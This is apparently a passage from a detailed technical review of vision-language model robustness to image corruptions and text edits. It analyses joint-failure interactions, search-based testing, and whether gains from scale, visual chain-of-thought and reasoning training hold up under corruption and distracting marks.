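| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.00 |

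The interaction is less than a tenth of a point for every model, so the separate results predict the joint averages almost exactly.

An average of zero doesn't mean that the two changes never interact, because opposite effects can cancel out. For a question that the model answers correctly on the clean input, the main possibilities are:

| Only one input altered | Only the other altered | Both altered | Contribution to the interaction |
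|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −1 |

In the first row, the model fails only when the image and text are both altered. In the third, either change alone causes a failure, so the same question counts in both separate drops but only once in the joint drop. In the fourth, the second change happens to undo the harm of the first. An interaction near zero means that first-row cases are about as common as third- and fourth-row cases combined, apart from a small effect of questions that the model got wrong on the clean input.

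Results are less regular when the damage is heavier. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take text, pictures and sound on 273 multiple-choice questions, with severities from 10 to 70. In four models, they also damaged different inputs together. The table compares the drops for two of these models when words were missing from the text and noise covered the pictures. The figures are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction.

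| Severity (missing words / noise) | Gemini 3 Flash: sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus: sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 15.4 | 9.4 | −6.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 | +2.9 |
| 30 / 70 | 22.1 | 10.8 | −11.3 | 4.7 | 10.6 | +5.9 |
| 70 / 30 | 20.0 | 8.5 | −11.5 | 10.8 | 3.3 | −7.6 |
| 70 / 70 | 26.7 | 9.5 | −17.2 | 12.8 | 7.8 | −5.0 |

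The average interaction is −11.5 points for Gemini and −0.9 for Qwen. When the separate drops are large, the joint drop is normally somewhat smaller than their sum, because more of the same questions fail under both alterations. But if the two kinds of failure were independent, this overlap would reduce Gemini's expected joint drop at 70 / 70 only from 26.7 points to 24.5. The actual drop was 9.5 points.

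The negative interactions are probably exaggerated. With severe word loss alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.4%. When severe noise was also added to the pictures, its score rose to 71.4%, and the other three models also improved. Noise can't restore missing words, so the joint scores probably come from an easier set of inputs. Reviewers discarded about a fifth of the altered pictures and sounds because people couldn't interpret them, although they discarded less than 12% of the noisy pictures.

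The same problem affects the main finding of Kang and colleagues. When the images had severe noise, all 14 models they tested did worse with mild word loss in the text than with severe word loss. They suggest that a model may rely more on the images when the text is obviously broken. But the difference is only 1 to 3 points in the four models with detailed results, and all 14 models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

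### Failures that only the combination reveals

Behind the additive averages in the study by Wan and Wang, many questions fail only when both inputs change. Qwen2.5-VL answered 1,072 of their 1,500 questions correctly on clean inputs, and Qwen3-VL answered 1,134. Those questions divide into three groups:

| Result for questions answered correctly when clean | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
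| Failed at least one of 40 single-modality tests | 532 | 476 |
| Passed all 40, but failed at least one of 400 joint tests | 155 | 170 |
| Passed everything | 385 | 488 |

Single-modality tests therefore reveal most of the fragile questions. But some questions that pass all of these tests still fail at least one joint test: 155 of 540 (28.7%) for Qwen2.5-VL, 170 of 658 (25.8%) for Qwen3-VL, 21.3% for LLaVA, and 61.4% for BLIP-2.

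The models fail only a few joint tests for each affected question. Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 of the joint inputs for its 540 questions (0.51%), or about seven for each affected question. Qwen3-VL failed 0.42%. Among joint inputs in which both the image and the question changed, the failure rates are 0.89% for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.74% for Qwen3-VL.

One of Wan and Wang's examples is a question from VQAv2 that Qwen2.5-VL answers with a colour:

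| Photograph | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Black |
| Blurred, radius 1 pixel | Clean | Black |
| Clean | Some letters replaced by lookalikes, level 2 | Black |
| Blurred, radius 1 pixel | Same letters replaced | Brown |

Both changes are mild. The blur is the weakest in the benchmark, and the text edit is the second weakest of four levels. On this question, the model passes all 40 tests that alter only the image or only the text. It also passes all 25 tests that pair an image corruption with a text edit, both at their strongest. It fails four of the 400 joint tests, and all four combine blur with lookalike letters. Wan and Wang picked this case and one other from 3,237 eligible failures, so it may not be typical.

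Testing only the 25 strongest pairs would therefore miss some fragile questions. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 tests on 448 questions, but failed at least one other test in the grid on 63 of them (14.1%). Qwen3-VL did so on 63 of 551 (11.4%). Running all 100 tests with equal image and text levels reduced these shares to 8.1% and 7.1%.

The benchmark draws each level's text edits separately, which is a simpler explanation for this result than the idea that mild damage can be more dangerous than severe damage. More than half of the 63 questions missed for Qwen2.5-VL failed when the strongest image corruption was combined with a level-3 text edit. In those cases, the image file was the same as in the strongest pair, and only the edit to the question differed.

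The gap may therefore come largely from trying more edits rather than milder ones. Running the 25 strongest pairs several times with newly drawn edits would show how much of the gap remains.

### Is this just the result of 400 tries?

Calling a question fragile if it fails any of 400 tests is a strict criterion. Even a very reliable model would fail some questions if it had enough chances. If every joint input had an independent 0.514% chance of failure, the observed rate for Qwen2.5-VL, the share of questions with at least one failure would be

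$$1 - (1 - 0.00514)^{400} \approx 87\%.$$

The actual share of questions that fail at least one test is 29%, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of questions. If failures were independent and just frequent enough for 28.7% of questions to fail at least one test, 4.6% would fail two or more, but 21.9% actually do. For Qwen3-VL, 3.7% would fail two or more, but 20.4% do. Wani and colleagues found a similar concentration when they altered only the pictures. This pattern would make sense if some questions are close to a tipping point, where many different small changes can switch the answer.

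The 29% figure still depends on the set of tests. When Wan and Wang used only three types of image corruption and three types of text edit (144 joint tests), an average of 16.4% of questions failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL. A larger set would probably reveal more failures. For a user whose question passes the separate tests, the chance that one random combination fails is more relevant. For Qwen2.5-VL, that chance is about 1 in 110 when both inputs actually change.

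To check whether the failures were due to chance variation in computation, Wan and Wang also reran all 1,111 failures of Qwen2.5-VL and all 1,098 of Qwen3-VL, along with an equal number of joint inputs that had passed for the same questions. About 90% of the failures occurred again, while only 0.3% of the passing inputs for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL became failures. The models used no random sampling, but the rerun processed one input at a time instead of four or six, which can slightly change the numerical results.

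The 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL have about 61,000 passing joint inputs, far more than the number of failures. At the observed change rate of 0.3%, a full rerun would turn roughly 160 of these passes into failures, compared with 113 old failures that disappeared. That estimate rests on only three changed answers, but it suggests that the list of failures would differ between runs while the total stayed about the same. Most of the affected questions are stable, since the model failed at least one of the same tests again on 151 of the 155. For 148 of them, it also still passed the corresponding clean and single-modality tests.

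Grading errors are another possible explanation. Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the same family as two of the tested models, graded every answer that didn't exactly match a reference. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single grading error would make a sound question look fragile. They confirmed 57 (80%) after resolving disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format.

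If the other 20% were all errors, about seven of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions would no longer count, and its share of affected questions would fall from 28.7% to about 27%. The researchers did the review themselves and looked at only 20 passing answers for comparison, so the check provides little evidence about failures the grader missed. It is still good evidence that grading errors don't explain the result.

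### Choosing which combinations to test

Fragile questions tend to fail under the same combinations of image and text changes in different models. The worst combination for both Qwen models was blur with keyboard typos. Even when a model had passed the clean test and the tests with blur alone and typos alone, this combination caused failures in 4.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL.

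Wan and Wang used this similarity to decide which tests to run first. They counted how often the other three models failed each of the 400 combinations, ranked the combinations by that count, and tested the ranking on images they hadn't used to make it. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found with 25 joint tests per question.

| Order of tests | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
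|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent failures of other models first | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Strongest changes first | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Every pair of settings covered once | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Random order | 40% | 43% | 44% |

The third method, a standard one from software testing, chooses 25 tests so that any two settings, such as "blur" and "text level 3", occur together at least once. It finds fewer failures than starting with the strongest changes, because many of its tests use harmless combinations.

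With ten tests, following the ranking from other models finds about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, while starting with the strongest changes finds about 30%. For BLIP-2, the advantage at 25 tests is 5 points and could be due to chance. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage for the Qwen models, since each one's ranking includes failures of the other.

The ranking saves model calls only if someone has already run the full grid. Collecting the other models' results takes roughly 330,000 to 420,000 calls, while screening a new model on 300 questions with the finished ranking takes 10,000 to 13,000. This method makes sense for a team that tests successive model versions, but not for a single test.

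### Accumulated damage or a true interaction?

A failure that appears only when the image and the question are altered together can arise in two ways. Each change might make a wrong answer more likely, but not by enough to cause an error on its own. Or one change might alter the effect of the other. *VLTest* describes a way to distinguish these cases for models whose answer probabilities are available.

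Let $m$ be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gives on the joint input. The model prefers the right answer when $m$ is positive. If the two changes simply add up, the margin on the joint input should be

$$\tilde{m}_{\text{joint}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose the margin for platform 4 is 3.0 on the traveller's clean input, 1.2 with only the blur and 1.1 with only the typing errors. The model answers correctly in all three cases. But the blur lowers the margin by 1.8 and the errors lower it by 1.9, so together they should lower it to −0.7 and produce a wrong answer, which would be an additive failure. If the two separate margins were instead 2.5 and 2.2, the predicted joint margin would be +1.7, and a wrong answer on the joint input would be an interaction failure.

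Of the 84,768 joint failures that the researchers could classify this way, 16.5% were interaction failures and 83.5% were additive. In the typical case, the joint margin was slightly better than predicted, so the two changes partly offset each other.

A model can pass two separate tests and fail the joint one without any special weakness to paired damage, if each change uses up more than half of its margin but not all of it. This helps explain how Wan and Wang could find both additive averages and hundreds of failures that appear only in combination. But the margins in *VLTest* come from older or specialised models such as ViLT and PaliGemma. Nobody has made the same measurement on the Qwen failures, so for them this explanation remains a plausible guess.

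The method also checks more carefully than most that a failure is real. One program edits the image by encoding it as a grid of reusable visual codes, replacing the 15 most common codes with others, and decoding the result. Encoding and decoding can alter details on their own, so the program also encodes and decodes the clean image, which gives all four inputs the same artefacts. Another program paraphrases the text and replaces some words.

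A separate model, Llama-4-Maverick, then evaluates each altered input. It first checks whether the original answer is still correct, without access to the tested model's answer, and then checks whether the tested model was wrong. A joint failure counts only if the original answer holds for all the altered inputs and the tested model answers correctly both when only the image is altered and when only the question is altered.

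In one example, an edit to the image changes the shading of some donuts, and the question is reworded from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answers "brown" when neither or only one of them is changed, but "yellow" when both are.

These checks rejected 22.5% of 110,152 apparent joint failures. In 8.3% of the cases, each edit preserved the answer when applied alone, but the two together changed it. Checking the image and the question separately would miss these cases. This may be a weakness in Wan and Wang's benchmark, where people checked only the edited questions, although blur and typing errors are less likely to change an answer than new shading and new words.

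Human reviewers agreed with 90% to 95% of the joint failures they checked, depending on the task. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 cases, so the true rate could be as low as about 75%.

Joint failures were far more common in *VLTest* than in Wan and Wang's grid, where the rate was about five per 1,000 tests. In *VLTest*, the rate per 1,000 joint tests was 148 to 250 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 122 to 173 for GPT-4o mini, and 125 to 194 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *VLTest* uses stronger edits and accepts any input that the model answers correctly before editing, while Wan and Wang's figure covers only questions that had already passed 40 tests. *VLTest* also ran 1,000 joint tests per input, and 98% of the starting inputs for the specialised models had at least one joint failure. The share of "affected questions" therefore means little without the number of tests per question and the strength of the edits.

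### Searching for the smallest damaging change

A fixed grid of strengths can miss a failure that lies between its levels. MoST, the testing tool in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, instead searches over continuous strengths. The task is localisation, and the tool scores each box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, so a perfect box scores 1.

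MoST uses 12 types of image change and eight types of text change, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The search starts with 50 weak combinations, keeps those that do the most harm for the least change, varies them, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. It can stop once the overlap is 0.25 or less and the image and text changes are both below set limits. MoST runs the search separately with only image changes, only text changes, or both.

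The researchers tested four open models, using only pictures on which the model's box, before any alteration, had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct box. The table gives the results for photographs containing one object. A search succeeds if it makes the model produce badly placed boxes, no boxes or a reply that a program can't read.

| Model | Pictures used | Image changes only | Text changes only | Both |
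|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 6% | 94% | 93% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 52 | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 78% | 91% | 97% |
| Nemotron3 Nano Omni-30B | 96 | 21% | 100% | 84% |

For Kimi, most of these failures are unreadable replies, which are a problem for software that relies on the model but are weak evidence of how well it sees. If only misplaced or missing boxes count, its failure rates fall to between 8% and 15%.

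Across all four models and four kinds of scene, changing both the image and the text succeeded about as often as changing only the text, but it needed significantly smaller text edits in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene. The design explains part of this reduction. The strengths of all the changes can add up to at most 1, and a joint search divides that total between image and text, so it starts with weaker text edits. Success rarely fell despite the smaller text edits, which is more informative than the reduction itself.

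The results for driving scenes are much less certain. The paper describes 100 driving images, but its percentages fit a set of 56. After the researchers removed the images that each model already got wrong unaltered, only 10 would have remained for Qwen, 20 for Kimi, 6 for InternVL and 15 for Nemotron. InternVL's 100% failure rate under text changes would then mean six failures out of six.

Paid volunteers judged 144 altered inputs to test whether people could still do the task. They found the inputs clear enough in 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on the model the input was designed to defeat. On the inputs they accepted, their boxes had an average overlap of 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. Even when every rejected input counted as zero, people scored 0.30 to 0.42.

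This suggests that many of the inputs still contained enough information. But the search had selected inputs on which the models did badly, so people were bound to have some advantage. The volunteers also disagreed a lot about which inputs were usable, with a chance-corrected agreement score of only 0.2 out of 1. There is no human score on the clean pictures, so it's unclear how much the changes harmed people's performance.

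The success rates also don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, where a user sends one photograph whose blur wasn't chosen to make the model fail. One search can try 5,050 candidates and succeeds if any of them works. With image changes alone, the search against Qwen on single-object pictures tried about 4,500 candidates on average and still usually failed.

### Which input is weaker?

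Wan and Wang compared the effects of changing the image and changing the text on 469 questions that all four of their models answered correctly when neither was altered. LLaVA failed 1.13 percentage points more often when the text changed than when the image did (95% interval 0.61 to 1.68). Qwen2.5-VL failed 1.88 points more often when the image changed (95% interval 1.09 to 2.70). Qwen3-VL showed no clear difference.

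This comparison understates how often text edits cause failures, because only about 55% of the edits changed the question, judging by the sets of questions that passed all the single-modality tests. The last column of the table uses that share to estimate the failure rate for questions that changed.

| Model | Failures, image altered | Failures, text edit applied | Failures, question actually changed (estimate) |
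|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 9.7% | 11.4% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

By this rough estimate, text edits do more harm than image corruptions in three of the models, and the two do about equal harm in Qwen2.5-VL. The original conclusion is still useful for someone who expects occasional typing errors and many questions without any, but it's a poor guide to what happens once an error occurs.

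*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* found stronger evidence of sensitivity to text changes than to image changes. Changing the image alone was never significantly more effective than the alternatives. For Qwen3-VL, changing the text was far more effective on ordinary photographs, but for Kimi and InternVL, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

Much of this is due to the task. A localisation prompt names the object to find, and MoST can replace that name with a synonym or with words that sound similar, such as "ella font" for "elephant". If the model can't work out the name, even a perfect image doesn't help. Wan and Wang instead protect the most important words, so their edits rarely hide the subject of the question. MoST can also insert invisible characters or put garbled text before the request, which goes well beyond ordinary typing errors.

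How the language model splits text into tokens can't be the whole explanation. InternVL3.5-8B uses a language model from the Qwen3 series and the same tokeniser as Qwen3-VL, yet image changes alone caused it to fail on 78% of the single-object pictures, compared with only 6% for Qwen3-VL. The pictures that passed the initial filter differ between the two models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

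In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's answers vary, rather than how often they are wrong, to estimate its uncertainty. For each question, they combined several paraphrases with several noisy copies of the picture, collected an answer for every combination, and grouped answers with the same meaning.

They then measured how far each group depended on the wording. If a group $c$ contains $n_c$ answers, of which $n_c(l)$ came from paraphrase $l$, its text purity is

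$$P_T(c) = \frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c}.$$

Image purity applies the same calculation to the noisy copies. Suppose each of eight paraphrases is paired with each of eight copies, giving 64 answers. If the answer depended only on the wording, and each paraphrase produced a different answer, text purity would be 100% and image purity 12.5%. If all 64 answers were the same, both would be 12.5%.

Huy and colleagues found that text purity was higher than image purity in all four models they tested. Text and image purity were 54% and 39% in Qwen2.5-VL, 54% and 43% in LLaVA-NeXT, 48% and 40% in InternVL3.5, and 37% and 35% in Gemma 3. They conclude that when both inputs change, wording drives most of the variation in the answers.

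But the text changes were much larger than the image changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 20, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about as strong as the mildest noise in ImageNet-C. The text changes were complete paraphrases. On the same dataset, the paraphrases moved the combined representation of image and question about four times as far as the noise did, by the researchers' own measure. The result is a good reason not to mix paraphrases with faint noise when measuring uncertainty about a picture, but it doesn't show that models are generally more sensitive to words than to images.

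All three comparisons depend on the relative strength of the image and text changes, which have no common unit. For example, there is no standard way to tell whether a blur radius of 2 pixels is a stronger change than a 20% chance of misspelling a word. A tester can therefore make a model look less robust to changes in either input by making those changes stronger.

One solution is to test each input over its whole range, from clean to useless. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes a suitable grid for cases where a picture and a passage of text give conflicting evidence. It crosses six levels of blur, up to 32 pixels, with six levels of word replacement, from none to all of the words. Each level of word replacement keeps the replacements from the level below.

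A fair comparison could use a grid like this with questions whose answers don't change. People would answer the questions first, with only the image or only the text altered. The tester would then pick the blur and the text edit that each lowered human accuracy by the same amount, say 5 points, and test the model with them. If the model lost 5 points with the blur and 15 with the text edit, the text would be its weaker input by a human standard. These matched settings would also show more clearly whether the two changes interact, because neither would dominate the joint result.

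## Do gains from larger models, reasoning and reinforcement learning survive?

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 60% on clean inputs to 45% on corrupted ones, while a better model's falls from 80% to 60%. The better model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 15, but its relative advantage is unchanged because both models retain 75% of their clean accuracy.

If two models retain the same share $R$ of their accuracy, the lead between them shrinks to $R$ times its clean size. The better model stays ahead as long as its retention is more than 60/80, or three-quarters, of the weaker model's, so in this example it could retain as little as 57% and still be more accurate. A more fragile model can therefore be the better choice for the traveller, who only cares how often the answer is right.

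A gain can also hold up in a third sense, if the model does better on corrupted inputs than its clean accuracy would lead us to expect. Taori and colleagues call this effective robustness. They fitted a curve $\beta$ through the scores of many ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under a shift from clean accuracy $A_0$, and measured how far a model lies above or below it:

$$\rho = A_{\text{pert}} - \beta(A_0).$$

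If models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 64% on the corrupted inputs, the better model's 60% gives it an effective robustness of −4 points, even though it outscores the weaker model and retains the same share of its clean accuracy. The measure separates resistance to corruption from general ability, but the result depends on which models are used to estimate the typical score.

### Larger models

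Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness "is not a function of parameter count". They cite severe-failure rates on MMBench of 3.8% for both the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models and between 8.3% and 9.8% for the three InternVL3.5 models.

Their published figures can also be used to check all three senses. A model's average drop over the 133 settings is its mean RCE multiplied by its visual gain. The prediction in the table comes from a straight line fitted to the MMBench scores of all nine models that answer directly.

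| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, corrupted | Retention | Difference from prediction | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 86.5% | 98% | +0.6 | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 87.7% | 97% | −0.3 | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 89.0% | 98% | +0.4 | 40.7% | 38.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 82.8% | 96% | −0.6 | 37.3% | 35.9% |
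| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 85.8% | 96% | −0.9 | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 83.9% | 97% | +0.1 | 42.0% | 41.2% |

The largest Qwen model keeps its lead over the smallest on both benchmarks when images are corrupted, although on MMMU-Pro the lead shrinks from 9.2 points to 6.6. For every model, accuracy on clean images predicts accuracy on corrupted images to within a point, and the small differences between predicted and actual accuracy don't follow model size. Larger models in this group are more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they are more accurate in general.

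Most of the settings in these averages are harmless. Both models do worst under strong upsampling, where Qwen3-VL-30B scores 61.3% on MMBench and the 4B model scores 62.1%, so the larger model no longer leads.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Qwen3-VL-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model. InternVL3.5-14B is less accurate than the 8B version even on clean MMBench images. The study includes no model with more than 30 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens in much larger ones.

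### Proprietary and open models

The most capable models are mostly proprietary, and they differ from open ones in training data and methods as well as size. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang and colleagues compared six proprietary models with eight that they class as open. The table averages their results at severity 70, the highest level, for six kinds of damage to the text or image.

| Damage at severity 70 | Points lost, proprietary | Points lost, open | Lead of proprietary models |
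|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.9 |
| Missing words | 12.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| Shuffled words | 9.7 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Noise on the picture | 11.6 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Typos | 6.3 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Changed exposure | 0.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Low resolution | −0.3 | 1.7 | 12.8 |

The proprietary models stay about 10 to 13 points ahead of the open models throughout. They lose about as much as the open models to noise and slightly more to missing words, two of the most harmful kinds of damage. The two groups differ most clearly on damage that does little harm, such as low resolution, where the open models lose a point or two and the proprietary ones lose almost nothing.

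All six proprietary models are versions of Gemini, so the results don't show how models from OpenAI or Anthropic would perform. With 273 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 to 3 points, so the apparent gains from lower resolution are probably due to chance. The table omits hidden regions and altered brightness because reviewers discarded 83% and 52% of those pictures, respectively, as impossible to interpret, and the remaining pictures are probably easier.

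A few models depart from the averages. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 73.6% on clean inputs, below all six Gemini models, but with heavy noise on the picture it scores 70.4% and beats four of them. A straight line fitted to all 14 models predicts 62.2% with that noise, so its effective robustness to noise is about 8 points. This is the largest departure from the line, so part of it may be luck, but it is much larger than anything in the comparison of model sizes.

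Newer versions of Gemini don't always keep their advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0 points on clean inputs and by 3.3 with heavy noise. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.0 points on clean inputs but trails it by 0.8 with noise. These differences are too small for firm conclusions about either pair.

### Looking at a crop before answering

A model can also gain accuracy by working in steps. In visual chain-of-thought, it first predicts a box around the relevant part of the picture, then crops that part and answers using both the crop and the whole picture. For the traveller's photograph, it would crop the row for the 9:40 and then read the platform number.

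In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without a cropping step. They used four datasets and 12 kinds of perturbation (eight ordinary corruptions and four adversarial attacks), for a total of 96 comparisons. Performance fell by an average of 26.3% with the crop and 18.6% without it, but the models were still more accurate with the crop in 79 of the 96 comparisons.

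The performance drop rate is a poor measure here because some of the clean scores are so low. When LLaVA was tested without the crop on a set of scanned receipts, zoom blur lowered its accuracy from 9% to 2%, which is a loss of 7 points but a drop rate of 78%.

The paper's two main tables also disagree in places. For the same blur on the receipts with the crop, one table lists a drop rate of 90.9%, while the other shows accuracy falling from 33% to 30%, a drop of 9.1%. The 90.9% is evidently the share of accuracy retained. Recalculating all 96 drop rates from the accuracies gives averages of 25.5% and 19.4%, so the errors don't overturn the result.

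Averaging the accuracies first avoids giving too much weight to very low scores. The table averages them this way across both models and the eight ordinary corruptions at their harshest level.

| Dataset | Without crop: clean, corrupted | With crop: clean, corrupted | Lead with crop: clean, corrupted | Retention without crop, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 58.0%, 62.0% | 76.0%, 69.5% | 18.0, 7.5 | 107%, 91% |
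| Receipts (SROIE) | 9.5%, 7.8% | 33.9%, 27.3% | 24.4, 19.5 | 82%, 81% |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 14.3%, 10.9% | 23.8%, 20.1% | 9.5, 9.2 | 76%, 84% |
| Photographs with writing (TextCaps) | 54.0%, 48.6% | 64.8%, 50.0% | 10.8, 1.4 | 90%, 77% |

Across all four datasets, the crop's lead shrinks from 15.7 points to 9.4, and retention is 84% with the crop and 95% without. This supports the claim that the crop makes the models more fragile on average, but the difference comes from the bird and photograph datasets. Retention on receipts is almost the same with or without the crop, and retention on documents is higher with it.

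The bird results are the least reliable. Corruption can't make a bird easier to recognise, yet accuracy without the crop rose by 4 points. The paper doesn't state how many questions each dataset had, but every bird score in its main results is an even number, which suggests about 50 bird questions. The standard error of a single score would then be 6 to 7 points, enough to explain the rise.

Xu and colleagues attribute the extra fragility to cropping. If the model misplaces its box on a corrupted image, it enlarges the wrong part. They found that relative losses were greater where corruption had made the boxes less accurate. This is reasonable evidence, although severe corruption would worsen both the boxes and the answers even if neither affected the other.

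A second test corrupted the crop as well as the original picture. Accuracy fell further in most cases, but this test is less useful because the crop comes from an already corrupted picture and is therefore damaged twice. Adding crops chosen by Grounding DINO, a separate program that finds objects from a description, raised accuracy under perturbation by 6% on average without retraining, as one would expect if badly placed boxes were part of the problem.

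### Models trained to reason

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing before they answer. The model produces several replies to a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes replies like the correct ones more likely.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares six models trained to reason against the models they came from. Five descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the sixth is the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. Each pair shares an architecture, so the comparison isolates the effect of training much better than a comparison across model families would. The tests used 14,956 questions from eight benchmarks and 20 types of corruption, one of which replaces the picture with a blank image.

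Training for reasoning made little difference to how many correct answers a model kept when pictures were corrupted. On questions that both the original model and its reasoning-trained version answered correctly with clean pictures, the original kept 1.9 percentage points more of its correct answers on average. In 91% of cases, either both models kept the correct answer or both lost it. For two unrelated models, that figure would normally be roughly 70–75%, because most correct answers survive corruption.

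Sun and colleagues conclude that models largely inherit their resistance to corruption from the base model. This is a fair summary, though the gap is larger in some pairs than in others. The share of correct answers retained was 5.8 points lower for R1-OneVision than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 2.7 points lower for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking than for the ordinary version, which answers without a long reasoning stage. The 90% intervals for both gaps exclude zero. OpenVLThinker's share was 0.6 points higher than its base model's. None of the six pairs shows a substantial improvement in retention.

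The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B shows how the same retention result can mean different things for accuracy:

| Benchmark | Ordinary version: clean, corrupted | Thinking version: clean, corrupted | Lead of thinking version: clean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 56.6%, 55.4% | 70.7%, 67.0% | 14.1, 11.6 |
| MMStar (general) | 64.1%, 57.9% | 73.5%, 64.3% | 9.3, 6.4 |
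| ChartQA (charts) | 79.9%, 54.0% | 86.6%, 54.3% | 6.7, 0.3 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 83.0%, 70.3% | 87.4%, 71.7% | 4.3, 1.4 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 92.3%, 76.1% | 88.5%, 71.0% | −3.8, −5.2 |

Most of the lead survives on MMMU, where much of the difficulty lies in the subject matter, but it almost disappears on charts. This may be because reasoning about a chart depends on values read from it, and reasoning can't recover a label that blur has erased. The scores are consistent with a test that used one corrupted version of each question, so the chart result is based on 2,500 corrupted images and is unlikely to be due to a few questions.

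A large gain on clean images can survive corruption even when the improved model retains a smaller share of its accuracy than its base model does. Vision-R1 beat its base model by 21.1 points on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with diagrams, and still led by 16.8 points when the images were corrupted. It retained 89% of its accuracy, compared with 97% for the base model, which had less accuracy to lose because it solved only a quarter of the problems with clean images.

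Saxena and colleagues compared their two thinking models, versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, with the ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. A thinking model has had extra training and also writes extra text before answering. Prompting an ordinary model to reason adds only the extra text, so the comparison helps separate the effects of the two.

### True but irrelevant marks

Sun and colleagues also built Distract-Bench, a benchmark whose pictures contain something misleading but, unlike blurred pictures, keep the evidence clear. In one example, the question asks which group of cartoon kittens matches a description. The altered picture has a red ring labelled "Five Cats" around a wrong option. The label is true but doesn't help answer the question.

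Annotators designed 100 such distractions by hand. GPT-5.5 used them as examples to write instructions for more edits, and an image generator carried them out. People then checked every picture, which left 506 questions from three benchmarks.

| Model | Clean | With distraction | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84% |
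| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 86% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95% |

Four of the six reasoning models beat their base models on the clean pictures, but only MMR1 still does with the distractions. The base models retain more of their performance than the reasoning models under the distractions, but not under ordinary corruptions applied to the same 506 questions, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the result.

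The five comparisons with Qwen2.5-VL-7B aren't independent. If that model did well on the distracted pictures by chance, all five models derived from it would look worse by comparison. The Qwen3-VL pair provides a separate check, but the two models' drops differ by only 2.8 points, or about 14 questions.

Sun and colleagues also examined whether the models mentioned the distraction in their replies. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned it in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its correct ones. They conclude that distractions enter the reasoning and cause errors. Examples in the paper fit that explanation, but the percentages alone can't establish it, because a model may also describe more of the picture when a question is difficult for it.

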